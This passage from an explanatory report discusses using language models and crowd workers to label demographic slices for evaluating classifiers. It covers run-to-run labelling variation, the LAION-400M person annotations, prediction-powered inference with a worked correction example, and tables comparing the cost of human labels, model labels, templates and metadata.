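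A model's fluent explanation is not evidence that its label is right. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), a study of hate speech aimed at particular identities, several models gave confident, well-structured reasons for wrong labels. Model size was also a poor guide to label quality, since the small Qwen 2.5 7B was more accurate and more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are old, but the advice to test a labeller on the relevant group and language still holds.

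### The same question, asked twice

A language model may label the same example differently when it is run again. Many users try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that outputs still varied. The problem remains with current services. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, calls its temperature-zero runs "near-deterministic" because the provider controls the hardware and request batching. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

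Variation between runs can be large when the property is hard to judge. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked for faults in written software requirements. At the same temperature, it found 20% of the faults in its worst run and 50% in its best. The ranges were similar at all five temperatures tested.

SemSlicer avoids this in its last step, because anyone can run Flan-T5-XXL on their own computer with fixed settings. The wording of the question still varies between runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated one automatic setting five times on the HateCheck slices, the F1 score of a single slice varied by up to 14 points, though the average over the seven slices varied by at most 3.5.

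An evaluator who relabels the data for each new version of a classifier may therefore mistake a change in the slice for a change in the classifier. Labelling once and storing the result prevents this, though the stored slice may still be wrong. Repeating the labelling a few times before storing it will show which examples are doubtful.

### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

Models can also label more images than crowd workers could. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used models to label the perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models.

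An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones on boxes that small. This left 199.9 million boxes. As in SemSlicer, larger models then labelled a sample and a smaller one labelled the rest. Three vision-language models judged three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 of the boxes on which the three models agreed, then used it to label all the boxes. For the rare "mixed" category, they also accepted some boxes on which only two models agreed.

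The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out images from this set, 95% on a dataset called Phase and 90% on FACET. The 97.2% figure is the least informative, because three models had already agreed on most of the test images and their answers were used as the correct labels. The researchers suspect that mistakes in FACET's labels lowered the classifier's score on that dataset.

For race and ethnicity, two people checked 648 images. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.638 with the classifier and 0.654 with each other. This suggests that the classifier is about as good as another observer, and that a better model could hardly score higher, because the observers disagree with each other. The labels are therefore suitable for slices by perceived race, but not for slices by how people identify.

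Girrbach and colleagues also tried keeping only the race labels the classifier was confident about. This made the labels more precise but increased the share of people labelled white, so the filter must have removed proportionally more people from the other groups. Discarding uncertain labels to get a cleaner slice may therefore reduce recall, and may do so for the groups under study.

### Correcting the figure with a random sample

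After a model has labelled the whole dataset, a person can label a random sample of it, and the evaluator can use the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, PPI is identical to a formula that survey statisticians published in 1976.

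Let g be 1 if an example belongs to the slice and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if the tested model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Slice accuracy is then a ratio of two averages over the whole dataset:

slice accuracy = mean of (g × c) ÷ mean of g

The evaluator knows c for every example, because the dataset has task labels, but knows the true g only for the sample. So each average is first calculated from the language model's labels for the whole dataset, and then corrected by the average error of those labels in the sample:

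corrected mean = mean using model labels − (sample mean using model labels − sample mean using human labels)

Suppose a dataset contains 20,000 harmless comments, and a language model puts 1,200 of them (6.0%) in the slice for Muslims. The toxicity classifier classifies 1,020 of these correctly, which is 5.1% of the dataset. The uncorrected accuracy is 5.1 ÷ 6.0, or 85%, with a standard interval of ±2 points. A person then reads 1,000 comments drawn at random.

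| Who puts the comment in the slice | Comments | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Person and language model | 42 | 33 |
| Language model only | 18 | 17 |
| Person only | 14 | 9 |
| Neither | 926 | Not needed |

In the sample, the language model's slice has 60 comments (6.0%) and the person's has 56 (5.6%), so the model's labels overstate the slice's share by 0.4 points. The classifier is right on 50 comments (5.0%) in the model's slice and 42 (4.2%) in the person's, an overstatement of 0.8 points. The corrected accuracy is:

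(5.1 − 0.8) ÷ (6.0 − 0.4) = 4.3 ÷ 5.6 = 76.8%

The uncorrected figure was about eight points too high, and its narrow interval gave no warning. To get an honest interval, the evaluator calculates the following for each of the 1,000 comments:

d = (human label − model label) × (c − 0.768)

The standard error is the standard deviation of d, divided by √1,000 and by 0.056, the corrected share of members. Here it gives an interval of about ±8 points. d is zero wherever the person and the model agree, so the 32 disagreements determine the width. Using only the 56 members that the person found would give 75% ± 11 points. Adding the model's labels therefore narrows the interval about as much as having the person read another 1,000 comments.

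About 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 14 missed members, so reading more of the model's slice would help little. The evaluator could instead have the model flag the excluded comments that were borderline, and sample those more heavily. If borderline comments are ten times as likely to enter the sample as other comments, each borderline comment must count a tenth as much in the estimate.

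### What the correction requires

The method's estimate is right on average even when the model labels badly, but bad labels can make it less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which the model's labels help. When applied to the share of examples that belong to a rare group, this condition requires a slice precision above roughly 50%. Below that, the basic formula gives a wider interval than the human labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the contribution of the model's labels by a weight, which is close to the slice precision for a rare group.

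The human-labelled examples must be sampled at random or with known probabilities. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested what happens when they are not, using conversations that users had rated for satisfaction. They made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates stayed biased however large the sample became, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Comments that reach a reviewer through complaints would have the same defect.

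The correction must also use a sample that played no part in refining the question. If an evaluator improves the question by studying 300 labelled comments and then uses the same 300 for the correction, the labeller will look better on them than on the rest of the dataset. Song and colleagues showed, using house prices, that reusing the training data gave intervals that were too narrow. A similar problem arises if the provider updates the model without notice and one version labels the sample while another labels the dataset.

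Each group needs its own correction. Mozer shows that applying one average correction to two groups leaves the error in the gap between them unchanged, because the correction cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. Labelling more examples does not help. A pooled correction would do no harm if the errors were the same in every group, but SemSlicer's scores on Civil Comments varied widely with the group that the comments mentioned. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no clear difference in how often a model disagreed with human raters from different demographic groups, in any of 21 tests, but it compared groups of raters, not groups mentioned in the text.

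Rare groups remain the hardest case. If a group makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five members. Kawano and colleagues address small groups by pulling each uncertain estimate towards the value that the other groups predict. The weight on a group's own estimate is:

variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance of the group's estimate)

If groups typically differ by 5 points and one group's estimate has a standard error of 10, the weight on that group's own estimate is 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 20%. A group measured at 70%, where the others predict 90%, would then get an estimate of 86%. This adjustment reduced errors on average in both datasets, but it can hide a group on which the model really does perform differently. The method also assumes that the evaluator knows which group each example belongs to and lacks only the grades. *Evaluating multiple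 models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) also addresses the problem of missing grades. For hospital patients, its method cut the error of performance estimates 5.3-fold for groups by sex and 2.4-fold for groups by age, compared with using the labelled patients alone.

### A demonstration on Civil Comments

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested a related correction on the Civil Comments data they had used to compare Perspective with human labels. They analysed how toxicity relates to the number of likes a comment receives and to whether it discloses a racial or ethnic identity, once with Perspective's labels and once with the human labels.

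With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the human labels showed no such relationship. In a second analysis, which predicted identity disclosure, the human labels showed a relationship with likes that Perspective's labels did not. TeBlunthuis and colleagues then gave their method Perspective's labels for all the comments and human labels for a random 10,000, about 2% of the total. They report that this corrected the errors in both analyses.

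Their method models how Perspective's label depends on the true label and on the comment's other properties, rather than subtracting an average error. For a comment without a human label, it uses both possible labels, each weighted by its probability. In simulations with classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate, it was the only one of the four corrections tested that gave sound estimates in every scenario. In one scenario, the uncorrected analysis got the direction of the relationship wrong.

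The demonstration concerns a task label, but the same approach applies to slice membership. A real application would be harder in one respect. The researchers left likes out of one error model because likes had almost no correlation with Perspective's mistakes. The interval they report for that correlation is so narrow that they must have calculated it from far more than 10,000 comments, whereas an evaluator would have only the sample. The method can fail if the error model omits something that matters, but subtracting the average error requires no such model.

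Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If crowd workers overlook indirect mentions of a group, the corrected figure will describe the slice they would have built, which omits examples that mention the group only indirectly.

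## What each source costs per usable test example

Yang and colleagues estimate that finding which of 6,000 Civil Comments texts belong to one group costs $432 with crowd workers and between $0.26 and $9.56 with SemSlicer, their language-model tool. According to the paper's *Cost Model* appendix, a crowd worker labels 180 texts an hour for about $13, or $0.072 per label. The small model SemSlicer uses to label the whole dataset costs $0.000043 per text, or $0.00028 when the prompt includes eight labelled examples. In the most expensive setting, $7.87 of the $9.56 pays a data scientist for eight minutes spent improving the question.

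### Raters and slices in the $432 estimate

The estimate assumes that one worker reads each text. Ten workers per text, the number who rated toxicity in Civil Comments, would cost $4,320.

It also assigns the full $432 to every slice, although a worker who reads a comment once can tick several groups. Splitting the $432 across the eight Civil Comments slices gives $54 per slice. Using ten raters raises that to $540, so the two corrections nearly cancel. Both figures are too low if a list of eight groups slows the workers down, and doubling their time would double the cost per slice.

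SemSlicer labels each group in a separate pass, so its cost grows with the number of slices. Eight slices in its best automatic setting cost about $13.50. A single rater who labels all eight groups in one pass at the assumed speed costs 32 times as much. For one slice in the same setting, Yang and colleagues' own figures imply that a rater costs about 256 times as much as SemSlicer.

The model's advantage disappears on very small datasets. Eight minutes of a data scientist's time costs as much as 109 crowd labels, so refining the question by hand saves money only if there are more than 109 texts to label. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that below 1,000 lines, setting up a model may take more time than it saves. The paper assumes that people label 120 lines an hour, which at $13 an hour would raise the price of a label from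 7 to 11 cents.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The crowd figures in *Cost Model* come from a software vendor's blog post, but prices in a recent study were similar. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports hiring six German speakers to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, including a platform fee equal to a third of wages. Most comments had one rater, but some had three or six, so there were 8,150 judgements at 5.1 cents each. The workers were paid for 26 hours, which implies 313 judgements an hour, though they may have worked longer.

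Harder tasks cost more. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd workers per example cost £0.41, about $0.55 at the exchange rate Hakimi and colleagues used. Discarding unreliable work also raises the price of each usable label. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to anyone of a certain kind or to one specific person. Four of each person's 48 comments were used to detect inattentive workers. If an evaluator pays for every label but discards a quarter of them, a price of 7.2 cents per label becomes 9.6 cents per usable label.

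Model prices vary far more. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) reports about $0.027 per 1,000 examples with DeepSeek-V3. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates prices per prediction from $0.00002 for Jev-1.13.0, the cheapest model it tested, to $0.28 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the most expensive. The table applies these prices to 6,000 examples.

| Labeller | Price per example | 6,000 examples |
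|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | $0.00002 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.000027 | $0.16 |
| SemSlicer's small model, with examples in the prompt | $0.00028 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.2, hostility to immigrants | $0.0011 | $6.50 |
| One crowd judgement, hostility to immigrants | $0.051 | $306 |
| One crowd judgement, Yang and colleagues' assumption | $0.072 | $432 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $0.28 | $1,680 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, sentiment task | $0.36 | $2,160 |
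| Three crowd workers, sentiment task | $0.55 | $3,280 |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. Most models cost less than a cent per example, but the two "Pro" models cost more than paying one crowd worker to answer a simple question. The GPT-5.2 Pro figure assumes about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per example, whereas SemSlicer's longer prompts for Civil Comments average about 630.

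Evaluators can reduce the cost further by putting several texts in one prompt. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes that waste to classifying one text at a time.

### The cost of finding one member

An evaluator pays for every text a worker reads but can use only the slice members the worker finds:

cost per member = label price ÷ (prevalence × recall)

About 30 of the 6,000 Civil Comments texts mention gay people, a prevalence of 0.5%. If one worker reads all 6,000 at $0.072 each and misses none of the 30, each text found costs $0.072 ÷ 0.005 = $14.40.

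Measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes up to 385 members. At this prevalence, a worker would have to read 77,000 comments to find them, which would take 428 hours and cost about $5,500. If the tested model's accuracy is near 83%, 217 members are enough and the cost falls to about $3,100. Comments about Muslims make up 5.2% of the *WILDS* test set, and finding 385 members of a group that common would cost about $530.

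Extra raters make rare groups very expensive to find. In the earlier illustration with five raters and a majority vote, recall was 86%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding each member would cost 5 × $0.072 ÷ (0.005 × 0.86), or about $84, and finding 385 members would cost about $32,000.

### Using a model to reduce the reading

By the same formula, filtering the data before people read it lowers the cost of each usable example. Hakimi and colleagues began with 277,902 comments and spent $6.14 using Llama 3.3 70B to select the 25,974 about immigration. GPT-5.2 then labelled 5,651 of these as hostile to immigrants. If the filter lost no hostile comments, they made up 2% of the original collection and 22% of the filtered one. At 8.3 cents per label, the filter reduced the cost of finding a hostile comment from about $4.10 to $0.38.

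Hakimi and colleagues checked the filter by having GPT-5.2 label 500 of the excluded comments, and it found none about immigration. Up to 0.6% of the excluded comments, or about 1,500, could still be about immigration. They acknowledge that human labels would make the check stronger.

Suppose an evaluator needs 385 comments from a group that makes up 0.5% of the data. Suppose also that a language model finds 80% of the group's comments and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The model would have to read 96,250 comments, which would cost about $104 at GPT-5.2's price. It would flag 2,300, and a person could check those for $166. The total is $270, or about $0.70 per comment from the group, compared with $14.40 when people read everything.

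The remaining problem is recall. About 96 of the 93,950 comments that the model left out belong in the slice, so a person would have to read nearly 1,000 of those comments to find one. At 7.2 cents per comment, finding each missed member would cost about $70, a hundred times the price of a member already in the slice.

The statistical correction described earlier saves less money than the filter. In that example, the model's labels for 20,000 comments would cost about $22 and replace about 1,000 human labels, which would cost $72 with one rater per comment. That saves about $50, or about $340 with five raters per comment.

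### Test suites

The price of a written test case does not depend on how rare the group is. The main costs are designing the suite and checking its cases.

Checking the HateCheck test cases cost an estimated £0.47 to £1.67 (about $0.60 to $2.20) for each of the 3,728 cases kept. Röttger and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour and had five of them read each of 3,901 cases, which makes 19,505 judgements. They do not report the hours. At an assumed 180 judgements an hour, the checks would have taken 108 hours and cost about £1,700. But each annotator had a week to label about 2,000 cases. If that took a full 40 hours, they made 50 judgements an hour and the checks would have cost about £6,200.

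These figures leave out the paid training, the 21 interviews and the writing. Röttger and colleagues created the cases over three weeks. If one person worked on them full time at $59 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues assume for a data scientist, the writing alone would cost about $7,000.

Adding a group is much cheaper because the templates already exist. Adding sentences about Sikhs for the 421 matched templates, for example, would require 2,105 judgements, which would cost about £190 at the faster speed. This cost doesn't depend on how often Sikhs appear in real comments.

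Generated cases look even cheaper, but much of the saving comes from checking fewer of them. Each example that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for SemSlicer cost about a cent. For *SEAHateCheck*, native speakers read only about 2% of the model-written cases.

Suppose three people check every case at 7.2 cents per judgement. About 83% of the template cases met the criteria, so each usable one would cost $0.26 to check. Only 72% of the model-written cases did, which raises the cost to $0.30. The true costs would be higher, because the annotators had linguistics training and answered several questions about each case. *SEAHateCheck* acknowledges that the need for validation offsets part of the savings.

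### Metadata and self-reported labels

Selecting examples by an existing metadata field costs almost nothing. To estimate the slice's precision to within ±5 points, one person would need to read at most 385 examples, for about $28.

Checking recall is cheap if the evaluator can guess where the missing members are. In the earlier shop example, 30 of the 300 reviews tagged as sports goods were about clothing, so a reader would find one missing clothing review in every ten read, at $0.72 for each one found. Reading health records doesn't reveal errors in race or ethnicity, so the evaluator has to ask patients or their parents.

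In image collections with self-reported gender or age, the evaluator pays to recruit and film each person. In the earlier example of repeated videos, each participant's videos provided as much information as about 1.6 independent videos, so an evaluator would need about 235 people from a group to match 385 independent videos.

### The sources compared

The costs per member below assume a group that makes up 0.5% of the data and, except for templates, 7.2 cents per human judgement.

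| Source | Fixed cost | Cost per usable member | Main error | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers read everything | Instructions, training and test questions | $14.40 with one rater, about $84 with five | Too few members, and missed indirect mentions | Calculate the confidence interval, and have a second team label a random sample |
| Language model selects, one person checks | About $8 to refine the question | About $0.70 | Missed members | Read a random sample of excluded examples, at about $70 per missed member found |
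| Templates | Several weeks of design and writing | About $0.60 to $2.20 for checking | Unrepresentative sentences | Test the same kinds of sentence in real data |
| Model-written text | Prompts and example cases | About $0.30 if three people check every case | Wrong task label or function, and too little variety | Have people judge group, task label and function separately, and compare with real examples |
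| Metadata | None if the field exists | Almost nothing | Missed members in related categories | Read examples from those categories, or ask the people concerned |
| Self-reported images | Consent process and filming set-up | Cost of one participant ÷ 1.6, per independent video | Unrealistic images of few people | Test the model on ordinary photographs, and count people instead of images |
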